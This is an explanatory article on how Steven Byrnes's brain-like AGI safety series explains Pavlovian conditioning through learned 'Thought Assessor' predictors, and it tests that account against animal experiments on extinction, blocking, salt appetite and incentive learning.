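# Pavlovian conditioning and learned predictors in Steven Byrnes's model of brain-like AGI

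## What is Pavlovian conditioning, and where does it enter Byrnes's model?

Pavlovian (or classical) conditioning is a kind of learning in which a cue that regularly comes before some event starts to trigger a reaction. It is named after the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov, who studied it in dogs around 1900. In a typical experiment, a tone sounds and, a second later, the experimenter puts food in a dog's mouth. On the first trial, the dog salivates at the food but not at the tone. After enough pairings, it also salivates at the tone, even when no food follows.

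Psychologists call the food the unconditioned stimulus, because it triggers salivation without any learning, and the tone the conditioned stimulus, because its effect is conditional on the pairing. The dog could already salivate, and it has learned to do so in response to the tone. If a light turns off a few seconds before an electric shock, an animal learns the connection much more weakly than if the shock comes while the light is still on. Psychologists call the version with a gap trace conditioning.

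In Pavlov's experiments, the food arrives whatever the dog does. In instrumental (or operant) conditioning, the outcome depends on an action. For example, a rat presses a lever, gets a food pellet, and then presses more often. The experimenter can always tell the two procedures apart because he or she built the apparatus, but the animal may or may not learn differently in each. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that the distinction matters as much to the rat as to the experimenter.

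### A question about AI and a brain in two parts

Byrnes, whom Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* introduces as a physicist turned AI safety researcher, came to conditioning through a question about safety. In his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he asks how people could safely use an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the general intellectual abilities of a human being, if they someday build one that learns and thinks by principles similar to the brain's. Byrnes calls this an open technical problem. He approaches it through the neuroscience of motivation, because understanding how a brain comes to want things helps in shaping what such a machine wants. He published the fifteen posts in 2022 and revised them in July 2024 and January 2026. He revised the fifth, which describes the learning circuit discussed here, again in May and June 2026, and the June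 version is current.

Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. In his account, its early outputs are random, and it learns everything it knows about the world within one lifetime. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate. It holds the circuits that the genome builds directly, such as one in mice that makes them run away from an expanding dark shape overhead (probably a bird).

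Many researchers reject the claim that the cortex starts without content. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, which announces the 2026 revision, Byrnes names most evolutionary psychologists as likely opponents, including Steven Pinker, because they think evolution equips the cortex with specialised modules. He expects support from computational neuroscientists in the connectionist tradition, such as Randall O'Reilly. The dispute matters for conditioning because Byrnes proposes learned predictors to solve a problem that arises only if the cortex starts without content.

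If the cortex learns its concepts during life, the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will come to represent soy sauce, debt, or the sound of a particular tone. So it cannot hard-wire a connection from a tone that signals food to the salivary glands. The innate circuits have their own crude sensory pathways, which can detect food on the tongue but not the thought of lunch. The brain therefore needs something that translates between learned thoughts, which are rich and vary from person to person, and a fixed set of innate reactions.

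### Innate categories, learned scores

Byrnes gives that job to what he calls Thought Assessors. Each is a learned predictor that takes the animal's current thought as input and outputs one number for one innate category, such as how much to salivate or whether to freeze. He supposes that a brain has dozens to hundreds of these for bodily reactions, and he calls them visceral Thought Assessors. Another, much larger one predicts valence, his word for the brain signal that marks the current thought as good (keep it, act on it) or bad (drop it).

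One reader of the series asked Byrnes where useful training comes from if the scores are learned, since learned scores would be worthless at the start of life. The reader also asked how hard-coded scores could apply to concepts that did not exist when the code was written. Byrnes replied that the categories are innate and only the scoring is learned. For example, everyone has predictors for goosebumps and grimacing, but no one has a predictor for debt. A person can still learn to get goosebumps at the thought of debt.

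Byrnes compared the arrangement to a school report card, where each pupil gets one grade for mathematics and another for English. A teaching assistant in each subject, standing for a Thought Assessor, does the marking. A professor in each subject, standing for a circuit in the Steering Subsystem, corrects grades that are badly off. The assistants begin by grading at random and, over time, learn from these corrections to grade properly. In the same way, when an animal gets a shock, the innate circuit for freezing sends its predictor a correction indicating that the predictor's output should already have been high.

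The innate circuits, which play the professor, can be simpler than the assistant because they mark its predictions after the event. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 4. The short-term predictor* gives the example of a golfer who hears someone shout "Fore!" and is hit in the face by a ball half a second later. To flinch in time, the golfer has to know what the shout means. Recognising afterwards that a flinch was called for only requires detecting the blow, which fixed wiring from the skin to the brainstem can do without any understanding of golf. Byrnes calls such a signal ground truth, because it indicates in hindsight what the prediction should have been.

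This division of labour lets an animal react to cues that none of its ancestors met. Someone who keeps hitting their head in a certain cave will learn to flinch on entering it, even if the cave is only a week old. The cue can also be something learned, such as the knowledge that one is playing golf or the look of a person swinging a club. But the learner usually has to get hit first, so Byrnes does not expect learned predictors to replace hardwired detectors. An innate flinch at any rapidly growing shape works from birth, and a brain can have both.

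Pavlovian conditioning enters Byrnes's model through learned predictors. Each innate reaction has its own predictor and supplies that predictor's corrections. The learning rule determines how the predictor turns these corrections into a reaction that comes well before the event.

### The Pavlovian terms, translated

Conditioning has a small place in the series. The fifth post offers five reasons for believing in an array of such predictors: it would be useful to an animal, it matches introspection, evolution could have built it in small steps, it fits what is known of the anatomy, and it makes sense of a range of findings in animal psychology. Pavlovian conditioning is the first finding named in the heading for the fifth reason. That subsection is very short, and the detail is in a separate piece, Byrnes's *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024).

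Byrnes matches the standard terms for Pavlovian conditioning to his own, using an "approximately equal" sign. He also warns that he will not try very hard to show that his framework is right and others are wrong. The translation is therefore an interpretation of known results. It could show that his model can account for conditioning, but any serious model of animal learning must do that, so the translation alone does not favour his model over its rivals.

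In Byrnes's terms, an unconditioned stimulus is a situation that triggers an innate behaviour program in the Steering Subsystem through that subsystem's own senses, without the cortex or amygdala playing a central part. When food touches the dog's tongue, taste signals reach the brainstem and the dog salivates. The food also causes ground truth to be sent to the salivation predictor, an effect that the term "unconditioned stimulus" does not convey. On the first trial, the predictor produced little or no output when the tone sounded, so the correction raises its output the next time circumstances are similar.

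Byrnes defines a conditioned stimulus as a situation that meets two conditions. First, an animal in that situation must reliably have thoughts that contain a particular feature, meaning a pattern of activity in the cortex. Second, a visceral Thought Assessor must already have learned to respond to that feature. A tone easily meets the first condition, since a sudden sound produces a clear and repeatable pattern in the auditory cortex. The pairings with food bring about the second. After that, the tone produces the pattern, and the Thought Assessor responds with a prediction. The Steering Subsystem has no independent evidence about food yet, so it follows the prediction and triggers salivation.

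In Byrnes's model, Pavlovian conditioning is the updating of a visceral Thought Assessor by supervised learning, in which a signal supplies the right answer after each attempt. One episode can update several predictors at once. If a shock makes a mouse freeze and raises its cortisol, a stress hormone, separate signals would correct the freezing predictor and the cortisol predictor. On this view, "the association between tone and shock" is shorthand for several smaller changes, which may happen at different speeds.

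Instrumental conditioning maps mostly onto the valence predictor. If the thought of pressing the lever has positive valence, the rat presses it. But Byrnes says the match is loose, because a thought can have positive valence even if the action was never rewarded. For example, a rat that has never mated may think of mating. The thought triggers visceral predictions, innate circuits respond to those predictions with positive valence, and the rat voluntarily acts on the thought.

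Byrnes is impatient with attempts to strictly separate Pavlovian from instrumental conditioning. In a 1983 book, the psychologist Nicholas Mackintosh discussed rats that had walked down a hallway to an empty box. Experimenters later put them directly into the same box with food in it, and the next time the rats were in the hallway, they ran. They had never been rewarded for running, so Mackintosh credited the Pavlovian link between box and food. Byrnes thinks the rats simply expected food at the end of the hallway and went to get it, and that such running should be called "instrumental" if anything should. Another experiment Mackintosh cited is harder to explain this way. The rats got food only if they took long enough to arrive, and about half the time or more they ran too fast and lost it. Byrnes attributes this to over-excitement. He may be right, but rats that adjusted their speed according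 to the consequences should have slowed down.

### Thoughts in place of stimuli

Byrnes objects that the textbook vocabulary describes conditioning in terms of stimuli, which are things outside the animal that an experimenter can see and control. In his model, a predictor receives the animal's thought rather than the stimulus itself. "Thought" here is broadly defined to include what the animal perceives, where it is and what it is doing. The reaction becomes attached to features of that thought.

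Byrnes expects neuroscientists to answer that they already know that brain activity, not the tone itself, triggers the reaction. He replies that terminology inherited from behaviourism, the school that confined psychology to observable stimuli and responses, still influences which hypotheses people think of. The wording makes almost no practical difference in the experiment with the tone and the food. The dog can hardly fail to hear the tone, so the stimulus and the thought occur together on every trial. Byrnes says that circumstances constrain thoughts. For example, a person sitting at a desk cannot sincerely believe that they are scuba diving.

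His second complaint is that plans, actions and expectations are features of thought too, and this is where the difference starts to matter. When someone gets up to open a window, the intention to open it is active in the cortex just as the sound of a tone would be, and a Thought Assessor can learn from it in the same way. A conditioned reaction therefore needs no conditioned stimulus in the room. For example, a person's heart may speed up when they decide to start a painful procedure. This would also explain why people have only indirect control over bodily reactions. Few can salivate on command as they can wiggle a thumb, but many can do it by thinking hard about food.

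Byrnes accepts that when a rat thinks about consequences more than a moment away, the thought tends not to set off strong visceral predictions, although it can still have strong valence. He illustrates this with a person whose crush has promised them a date once they find a proper job. Two months later, the person is spell-checking a cover letter. The hoped-for romance still motivates the work, but pressing the spell-check button doesn't make them blush or make their heart race. Byrnes regards this limit as incidental, a matter of how steeply visceral predictions fade with delay, and suspects that it may be weaker in monkeys and humans. A critic could fairly answer that if plans rarely produce visceral reactions in rats, the animal that laboratories study most, then the traditional picture, which separates reactions from planned actions, describes rats rather well.

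In 2018, the neuroscientists Joseph LeDoux and Nathaniel Daw presented a picture of that traditional sort when they classified the ways mammals defend themselves. Three of their six categories are reactions: reflexes such as startle, fixed reaction patterns such as freezing or flight, and habits. The other three are goal-directed actions, which differ in whether the animal predicts the outcome from direct experience of what the action leads to, by unconscious deliberation, or by conscious deliberation. LeDoux and Daw treat the innate responses as the foundation. A reflex is fast, involves few muscles and grows with the strength of the stimulus, while a fixed reaction pattern starts more slowly and may involve the whole body. Pavlovian conditioning can bring both under the control of learned cues.

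This agrees with Byrnes on the central point, that the reactions are innate and learning changes what triggers them. Startle complicates this, because a light that has preceded something unpleasant makes an animal startle more at a loud noise but does not make it startle on its own. Byrnes's model can accommodate this if the innate startle circuit takes the learned prediction as one of several inputs, but then a predictor's output is not always a weaker version of the reaction.

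LeDoux and Daw hold that external stimuli trigger reflexes and fixed reactions automatically, and they place forecasting in a different tier of behaviour. In Byrnes's model, by contrast, a forecast can itself make the animal freeze or salivate, through the same predictor that responds to the tone.

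## How does a predictor learn to react before the event?

Byrnes's short-term predictor predicts only a fraction of a second ahead. That is early enough for a flinch but not for digestion, where the body benefits from starting minutes before the meal. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 5. The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, Byrnes extends the predictor's range by feeding its output back to it as its own teaching signal. He calls the resulting loop a long-term predictor.

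His example is the production of digestive enzymes, a subject he admits to knowing nothing about, so the biology is only for illustration. A short-term predictor reads the animal's current thoughts and perceptions, which Byrnes calls the context, and outputs a number for how much enzyme to make. Learning pulls that number towards whatever the teaching signal turns out to be about 0.3 seconds later. (Byrnes made up the 0.3.)

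Innate circuits in the Steering Subsystem control a two-way switch downstream of the predictor. The switch is usually in defer-to-predictor mode, where the predictor's output sets how much enzyme the body makes and also returns as the teaching signal. In override mode, the innate circuits replace this output with their own value, which both sets enzyme production and trains the predictor.

The innate circuits override the predictor in two situations. They increase enzyme production if the animal is eating and has too little enzyme, and they stop production if it has been running for a long time and no food has come. Byrnes doubts that a real brain has such an all-or-nothing switch between the predictor and the innate circuits, and suggests that it probably blends their signals in changing proportions.

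### The learning rule

In the simplest version of such a predictor, each feature of the context has an input x, which is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and a weight w. The output V is the sum of the weights of all the features present. At every moment, the weights change as follows:

w ← w + α(target − V)x

The part in brackets is the error. The learning rate α sets how much of the error the predictor corrects at once, and the x at the end means that only the weights of features present at the time change. Byrnes does not commit to this form, but in a reply to a reader he sketched a predictor whose weights change to reduce the squared difference between output and teaching signal. For a predictor that simply adds up weights, this gives the rule above.

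The circuit's target is unusual. In override mode, the target is R, the value that the innate circuits supply. In defer-to-predictor mode, the target is V(next), the predictor's own output a moment later. The later output corrects the earlier one and never the reverse, which makes sense because the animal may have learned something in between.

Temporal difference (TD) learning, a standard method in AI, also corrects each prediction towards the next. Its usual target is r + γV(next), where r is the reward that has just arrived, V(next) is the next prediction, and γ is a discount, a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. *Loosely Consistent Emphatic Temporal-Difference Learning*, by He, Che and colleagues, builds on the error between this target and the current prediction. TD learning adds the reward to the next prediction, whereas an override in Byrnes's circuit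 replaces that prediction.

### The next event or the total

Suppose a dog is about to get three biscuits, one after another, each worth 10. With no discounting, the textbook value just before the first biscuit is 30, the sum of all three. In Byrnes's circuit it is 10, because the output moves only towards the next override. This suits salivation, since the dog needs saliva for the next biscuit. It is more controversial for valence, the signal of how good a thought is, because reinforcement learning papers all use the sum.

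Byrnes uses the experience of stubbing a toe to argue for the switch. Sometimes it hurts for 20 seconds and sometimes for 40, but he doesn't think of the longer pain as twice as bad, and five minutes later he wouldn't remember which was which. If each second of pain counts as −1, the sum gives −20 and −40, while the switch gives −1 both times. This resembles what psychologists call the peak-end rule, in which people judge an episode by its most intense moment and its end, and largely neglect how long it lasted.

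This evidence is weak because it concerns how people remember pain, and a brain could add up pain second by second while learning and still remember the total poorly. Byrnes accepts that the sum is possible if the reward can depend on the current prediction, in which case each scheme can reproduce the other. For example, if r equals R − γV(next), the textbook target, r + γV(next), becomes R.

A predictor of the next event can still take later consequences into account. Byrnes imagines that if he eats a tasty jelly bean, a monster will bite his arm off tomorrow. The next override after eating would be the pleasant taste, but he says he would still leave the jelly bean alone, because he would be thinking about tomorrow and that thought makes the plan seem bad now. The foresight must therefore come from the content of the thought, not from the switch.

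In many cases, predicting the next reward is the same as predicting the total future reward. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, got a single reward at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so the two were equal. They are also equal in a conditioning trial with one piece of food, if the trial is considered on its own and without discounting.

### Three moments of a tone

Suppose a tone lasts for three moments, A, B and C, and food worth 10 arrives right after C. The learning rate is 0.5 and all weights start at zero. We first treat each moment as a separate input, as if the animal could not tell that B continues the sound from A.

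On the first trial, the weights at A and B don't change, because the outputs there are zero and so are the outputs that follow them. At C the target is 10, and the weight rises halfway, to 5. On the second trial, the output after B is 5, so the weight at B rises to 2.5. The weight at A doesn't start to rise until the third trial.

| After trial | Output at A | Output at B | Output at C | Output at every moment, with one persistent input |
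|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 5 | 8.75 | 8.75 |

With separate inputs, the prediction moves back by one moment per trial. That is fast enough for a short tone, but ten minutes contain 2,000 steps of 0.3 seconds, so an animal would need 2,000 meals before the output ten minutes ahead began to rise. This slowness is a familiar complaint about TD learning. Byrnes points out that people plan a holiday a month ahead, which would take about ten million holidays to learn at this rate.

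Byrnes's answer is in the last column. Suppose that a single thought, "food is coming", stays active throughout the tone. During A and B, the output is its own target, so there is no error. At C, just before the food, the error is 10 and the weight rises to 5. Since the same weight produces the output at every moment, the correction at C also raises the output at A. One trial is enough for the reaction to start at the beginning of the tone.

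Byrnes gives the example of someone who feels cold, thinks of a cosy sweater and goes upstairs to put it on. What the person sees changes on the way, but the idea of putting on the sweater lasts the whole thirty seconds, and the predictor can learn in one step to respond to it. A realistic context would contain both changing and persistent inputs. If the tone example has a persistent thought as well as a separate input for each moment, the thought and the input for C share the correction at C equally, and after one trial the output is 5 at A and B and 10 at C. The reaction would start early and get stronger when the food was close.

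On its first trial, a dog has no thought that food is coming. In Byrnes's model, the cortex has to learn that the tone leads to food. The speed of conditioning therefore depends partly on how quickly the cortex forms the right thought, a factor the rule does not include. A tone that is still sounding when the food arrives can serve as the persistent input. If the tone stops before the food arrives, the animal needs a memory or an expectation to bridge the gap.

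Thoughts also interrupt each other. Someone doing mathematics homework considers taking the square root of both sides of an equation, and 0.2 seconds later a phone alarm reminds them of an appointment. The plain rule would correct the value of the square-root idea towards the value of the appointment, even though the two are unrelated. In a passage added in June 2026, Byrnes proposes that the brain briefly sets the learning rate to zero at such moments.

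Mistakes can also travel back along a chain of predictions. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* describes an AI version, in which developers train each forecast on the next one and only the last on what actually happened. In theory, the best strategy at every step is to forecast the final outcome without bias. But if the forecasts share a bias towards optimism, it compounds with each step back from the outcome. A brain that went a long time between overrides could have the same problem.

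### Blocking and second-order conditioning

In the late 1960s, the psychologist Leon Kamin reported that once an animal has learned that a tone predicts an event, it learns very little about a light added to the tone. This effect, called blocking, follows from the rule. If the tone's weight is already 10 and the light's is zero, the output for both together is 10. Food worth 10 then produces no error, so the light's weight stays at zero. For an animal new to both cues, the error would be 10, each weight would rise by 5, and the light alone would then produce an output of 5.

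Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner gave this explanation of blocking in 1972, proposing that all the cues present share a single error. It also applies to Byrnes's circuit. If the animal already has enough enzyme when the food comes, the innate circuits may not intervene, or they may send a value equal to the predictor's output. The error is zero either way. Many other models of learning also share the error among cues, so blocking is no reason to prefer Byrnes's.

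Second-order conditioning depends on the loop. Suppose the tone has a weight of 10, and experimenters turn a light on and off just before the tone and give no food. When the light is on, the circuit is in defer-to-predictor mode, so the target is the predictor's output a moment later, which is 10 because of the tone. The light's weight rises to 5, although the light has never come before food. Rescorla and Wagner's rule cannot produce this result because it compares the cues with the event itself, which never happens here.

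The effect should not last, though, because the tone is no longer followed by food. The tone's weight falls to 5 after the first pairing, 2.5 after the second and 1.25 after the third. The light's weight stays at 5 after the second pairing and drops to 3.75 after the third.

### Extinction and the ladder

Extinction is the fading of a learned reaction when the event stops coming. In the example, the tone gives way to silence, when the predictor's output is close to zero. That later output becomes the target for its output during the tone, so the change from tone to silence is enough to weaken the reaction without an override.

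If the context stays the same, the output has only itself as a target, so there is never an error and the reaction could go on indefinitely. Byrnes finds a possible example in *Feeling Great*, a book by the psychiatrist David Burns. As a schoolboy, Burns was afraid of heights but wanted to join the stage crew for a play. The drama teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder, with nothing nearby to hold on to, and wait for the fear to go away. Burns stood there terrified for about ten minutes, and then a few more, until the anxiety suddenly disappeared.

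On Byrnes's reading, the fear predictors kept receiving the same context, so they kept producing the same high output and learned nothing during those minutes. Eventually an innate circuit overrode them and forced heart rate and cortisol back to normal, because the body cannot keep burning energy on an emergency in which nothing happens. The override created a large prediction error, which changed the predictors.

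Byrnes adds in a comment that the learning would have happened while Burns was calm but still on the ladder, probably for at least five or ten seconds. If someone had magically whisked him off as soon as he felt calm, Byrnes would be much less confident that the cure would last. This suggests a test. People who come down just before their fear subsides should gain almost nothing, however long they have stood there, while a few seconds of calm at the top should make a big difference. So far, the only evidence is Burns's own story, told as a therapist, about his boyhood. In the July 2024 version of the fifth post, Byrnes wrote that his interpretation felt like "speculation piled on top of speculation", though he thought it was right.

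Byrnes also writes that the predictors "were all edited" and that Burns was no longer afraid of heights from then on. But extinguished reactions often come back, which should not happen if editing removed the old learning. Pavlov found that extinguished salivation returned after a rest, which psychologists call spontaneous recovery. The psychologist Mark Bouton studied a related effect called renewal. Rats that learn to fear a cue in one chamber and lose the fear in another become afraid of the cue again when they return to the first. Bouton concluded that extinction leaves much of the original learning in place and adds new learning that depends on the context.

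The circuit accounts for renewal better than Byrnes's wording suggests. Suppose the tone has a weight of 10 and the second chamber is an input with a weight of zero. When an override to zero arrives in that chamber, the two inputs split the error of −10 equally, so the tone's weight falls to 5 and the chamber's falls to −5. Together they produce zero, and the rat is calm. In the first chamber the −5 is absent, so the tone produces an output of 5. Similarly, part of what Burns learned would have been specific to that ladder, that theatre and having a teacher below, so some of the fear could return on a cliff.

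Spontaneous recovery is harder to explain, because the place is the same and only time has passed. Bouton treats the passage of time as a change of context. Byrnes could do the same if some of the predictor's inputs drift from day to day, but that is an extra assumption.

### Does the output predict the next override?

The extinction example relied on the predictor's output being close to zero in silence. This is puzzling given Byrnes's general description of the circuit, in which training pushes the predictor to output whatever the next override will be, even if it is a long way off. Between trials, the next override will often be the arrival of food, so taken literally, the description implies that the dog should keep salivating between trials.

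A reader commented on the post that the circuit's output can be correct without predicting the next override. Suppose a person ate an hour ago and isn't thinking about food, and the output is 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, which is a sensible amount of enzyme. The next override will probably be a 10, when the person next eats. It would be a 0 only if the body made too much enzyme first, and the low output prevents that. The reader suggested that it might be better to think of the circuit as a control system, which works by preventing the errors that would trigger an override. The reader accepted Byrnes's description for cases where the output doesn't affect what comes next, such as bracing on a rollercoaster, which doesn't change which way the car turns.

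Byrnes first replied with the analogy of a blindfolded driver on a half-remembered go-kart track, who steers away from whichever side he expects to hit next. The reader answered that if the driver steers by exactly the right amount, he is equally likely to hit either side, so he can no longer predict which it will be.

Byrnes then clarified that he meant the output the circuit settles on after a very long time. He asked the reader to imagine a context that never changes and an output that starts at 2. That is usually too much enzyme, so 90% of overrides are 0 and 10% are 10. The average override is 1, so the output drifts down, which in turn changes the mix of overrides. At 1.8, 15% of overrides are 10 and the average is 1.5, so the output keeps falling. At 1.7, 17% are 10, so the average equals the output and the drift stops.

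The arithmetic is right, and it shows that an output can influence the overrides and still match them on average. But this works only if both kinds of override keep happening. Byrnes makes the same point about the go-kart, which must always have some chance of hitting either side. If the innate circuits never overrode outputs between 1 and 3, nothing would push the predictor towards one value in that range over another. The reader thought long periods without overrides were quite likely.

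Byrnes described an extreme case in which the override always equals the predictor's current output. The predictor would then keep its random starting value forever, and he would still be willing to call that a kind of prediction. He conceded that "prediction" normally suggests passively forecasting an independent event, and that he had criticised other people for using the word where that isn't so. He decided to keep the word but add some clarification. In Pavlov's procedure, the food comes whatever the dog does, so the output during the tone is a forecast in the ordinary sense. The objection to the word is stronger for the time between trials.

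Another reader questioned whether the output would stay steady. In defer-to-predictor mode, an output that rises and falls every 0.3 seconds also has no error, because it matches itself 0.3 seconds later. Byrnes agreed, but said a predictor with the same context and weights has to give the same output, and the weights change too slowly to start an oscillation. The reader replied that neurons can fire rhythmically on a constant input, and wondered whether epileptic seizures might result from such a loop becoming unstable. Byrnes thinks seizures have many causes and can start in brain areas that don't make this kind of prediction.

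A simulation could test both objections, but Byrnes says he has only run through the algorithm in his head. He is optimistic that it works as described, perhaps with adjustments. The reader who raised the problem about overrides hoped to write an executable model but wasn't sure of succeeding. In the 1980s, the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto simulated TD learning as a model of Pavlovian conditioning. But they used the textbook sum, and the animal's prediction in their model didn't affect when the teaching signal arrived.

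## How well does the model fit animal behaviour and the brain?

Byrnes's predictors learn from their errors. But a rat sometimes changes its reaction to a cue because its body has changed, before it has had any new experience. In other cases, its reaction changes only after new experience. Byrnes tests his model on one experiment of each kind.

### Salt and sugar water

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained rats with a lever that came out of the wall with a sound. A tube then squirted a 9% salt solution, three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A second lever came before sugar solution and a third before nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever, ignored the third, and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against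 the opposite wall.

The experimenters then injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the bodily signals of severe salt deficiency, which these rats had never experienced. The next day, they presented the levers without any liquid. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats went straight to it, sniffed it and gnawed it. They pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change.

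At that point, the rats had only ever found the solution disgusting. When they tasted it again later that day, they showed signs of enjoyment, such as sticking out their tongues and licking their paws, 40 times as often as before. Some days later, with their salt balance restored, they partly went back to avoiding the lever. Only about a dozen rats took part, but the effect was large. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that experience with the sugar lever may have helped the rats treat a piece of metal as attractive, though the third lever did not become more attractive.

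*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* recounts the other experiment, by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, from their 2002 review. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then tested them when they were thirsty instead of hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain.

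Other rats had earlier sessions in which sugar water and pellets simply turned up from time to time. Rats that were thirsty in these sessions later pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain, while rats that were hungry showed no preference. So a rat apparently has to drink sugar water while thirsty to learn how good it is in that state. Psychologists call this incentive learning. Yet the salt-deprived rats behaved as if they already knew how good salt would be.

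### Two routes to a new value

Byrnes thinks that a change in the body can change behaviour by two routes. In the first, learning makes a Thought Assessor's output depend on the state of the body. The valence predictor takes bodily feelings such as thirst as input, as part of the context. If a rat has drunk sugar water while thirsty, the predictor has learned to give a high output for that combination. When the rat is thirsty again and thinks of pressing the lever for sugar water, the output is high and the rat presses it.

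In the second route, the output stays the same and the Steering Subsystem responds to it differently. Suppose the salt lever raises a visceral prediction of salt to 8, whether or not the rat is short of salt. An innate rule in the hypothalamus or brainstem could turn that 8 into negative valence when the body has enough salt and positive valence when it doesn't. With this rule, the rat needs no earlier experience of salt deficiency. Natural selection would favour such a rule because salt deficiency can kill an animal before it learns by trial and error.

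Byrnes argues that the first route was unavailable in both experiments, because the rats had no relevant experience (apart from those that had drunk sugar water while thirsty). The second route worked for salt but not for sugar water. Presumably rats also have an innate rule that drinking is good when they are thirsty. But that rule acts only on a visceral prediction of drinking, and on Byrnes's account the thought of pressing the lever didn't produce one, so the innate circuits didn't give the sugar water a high value even though the cortex could foresee it.

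### Does delay make the difference?

Byrnes's main explanation is that visceral predictions fade much faster with delay than valence predictions do. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the salt arrived the moment it withdrew. Byrnes counts this as no delay, because the rat heard the same sound at the start as just before the squirt. Dickinson and Balleine's rats, by contrast, had to press the lever, walk to the dispenser, open its flap and drink.

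Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine and threw up that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to see the fruit, and he gagged when he put it in his mouth. Byrnes interprets this as showing that the distant prospect of watermelon still had positive valence, and only the immediate prospect triggered the visceral prediction of nausea.

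Balleine's first study of incentive learning, in 1992, contains a better-controlled comparison. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing it often when full, but they did not go into the food dispenser. Rats trained while full and tested while hungry did the opposite, pressing slowly but often opening the flap. The animal, the food and the change in hunger were the same for both actions, and the flap was closer to the food. The flap may also have smelled of food, which would let the innate circuits respond without any prediction. A more systematic study in 1995 found that incentive learning mattered slightly for almost immediate consequences and more for distant ones, which supports a gradual effect of delay.

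A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas looks at first like a counterexample. Their rats had to press a lever and then walk to a drink, yet they immediately pressed more when the experimenters deprived them of salt. In Byrnes's simplified description, the cage had one door with salt water behind it and another with plain water. For some rats, the lever opened the salt-water door, and the plain-water door opened by itself from time to time. For the others, the doors were swapped. In the test, with the doors shut and the lever disconnected, both groups pressed equally often.

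A rat that expected salt from the lever should have pressed more than one that expected plain water, but they pressed equally. Byrnes therefore thinks that being in the cage, where salt water had often been available, produced a weak visceral prediction of salt. The Steering Subsystem responded with positive valence for whatever the rat was thinking of doing, and pressing the lever was an obvious thing to do. This also fits the finding that rats pressed more if they had tasted the salt water more often. But Byrnes devised the explanation after the result. If it is right, the extra pressing should disappear if the same lever is in a cage where the rats have never had salt.

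The same reasoning reduces the original conflict. Dickinson and Balleine's cage had also provided sugar water, so thirst may have made their rats more active in general. That would have increased both lever presses and chain pulls, so comparing the two would not have revealed it. Robinson and Berridge measured whether a cue attracted the rats, which is an easier test to pass than choosing the correct action from two.

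### Several explanations for each result

Byrnes acknowledges that delay isn't the only possible explanation. Salt and sugar water may differ in how easily the brain predicts them, though he thinks the literature shows the same need for incentive learning when salt replaces sugar. Training also matters, because rats that have pressed a lever a huge number of times may keep pressing out of habit, without thinking of the outcome, in which case a change in the outcome's value makes no difference.

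Experimenters also can't easily be sure what a rat has never experienced. In 1996, Shipley and Colwill failed to reproduce the sugar-water result using more dilute sugar water. Their thirsty rats favoured the right action immediately. Dickinson and Balleine got the same outcome when they diluted theirs, and suggested that weak sugar water tastes like plain water, which every rat has drunk while thirsty. Byrnes raises a similar doubt about the salt study. The rats may occasionally have been slightly short of salt while eating slightly salty feed, and their valence predictors may have generalised from that. The first route would then be enough to explain the result. He doesn't think this happened, but says it is worth checking.

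Byrnes writes that he can usually list several quite different explanations for an experiment of this kind, even assuming his framework is right. He would rather learn about the brain by tracing connections between neurons, or by stimulating or destroying particular cells and seeing what the animal does.

### Rival accounts of the salt study

The salt result rules out the simple theory that rats store a single number for how good a lever is and act on that number alone. AI researchers call such a value model-free because using it requires no model of what will happen next. The salt lever's number would have stayed negative until the rats tasted salt again. Byrnes's valence predictor would have the same problem if it worked alone and had learned nothing about salt deficiency.

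One repair is to keep the stored value and adjust it according to the animal's bodily state. In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) multiply the learned value V by a state-dependent factor κ, or add the logarithm of κ to it. If V is −1.3 and κ is 5, multiplying gives −6.5, so the lever would become even more repellent. Adding the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.6, gives 0.3, so the lever would become mildly attractive. Multiplying by a negative number would also reverse the sign, but it would make the most disgusting of three salt solutions the best, whereas addition keeps them in the same order.

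Each appetite has its own κ, which applies to the cues for that appetite's reward. So the brain has to keep track of which reward a cue predicts, and the formula doesn't explain how. In Byrnes's model, the active visceral predictor indicates which reward the cue predicts.

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, propose that Pavlovian predictions can be model-based, meaning that the rat represents what is coming and works out its value at the time. But they see that if the rat searches through possible futures and looks up how good each one was, it will find only nasty memories of salt. In their image of the search as a tree, "a new leaf would be required somehow to bud." Byrnes's innate rule is a concrete proposal for where that leaf comes from. He objects to calling the rule "model-based" because the term would then cover both a fixed circuit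 in the hypothalamus and the cortex's learned understanding of the world.

Dayan and Berridge suggest that planned actions, by contrast, may depend on remembered enjoyment, so the rat has to taste the outcome again in its new state. They attribute the difference between the two experiments to Pavlovian versus instrumental learning, while Byrnes attributes it to delay. The evidence from the flap seems to support Byrnes's explanation, since opening the flap is an action with a consequence, just like pressing the lever. But Dayan and Berridge could reply that approaching a place where food appears is a Pavlovian reaction. The salt study can't be used to choose between the two explanations, because it was both Pavlovian and immediate.

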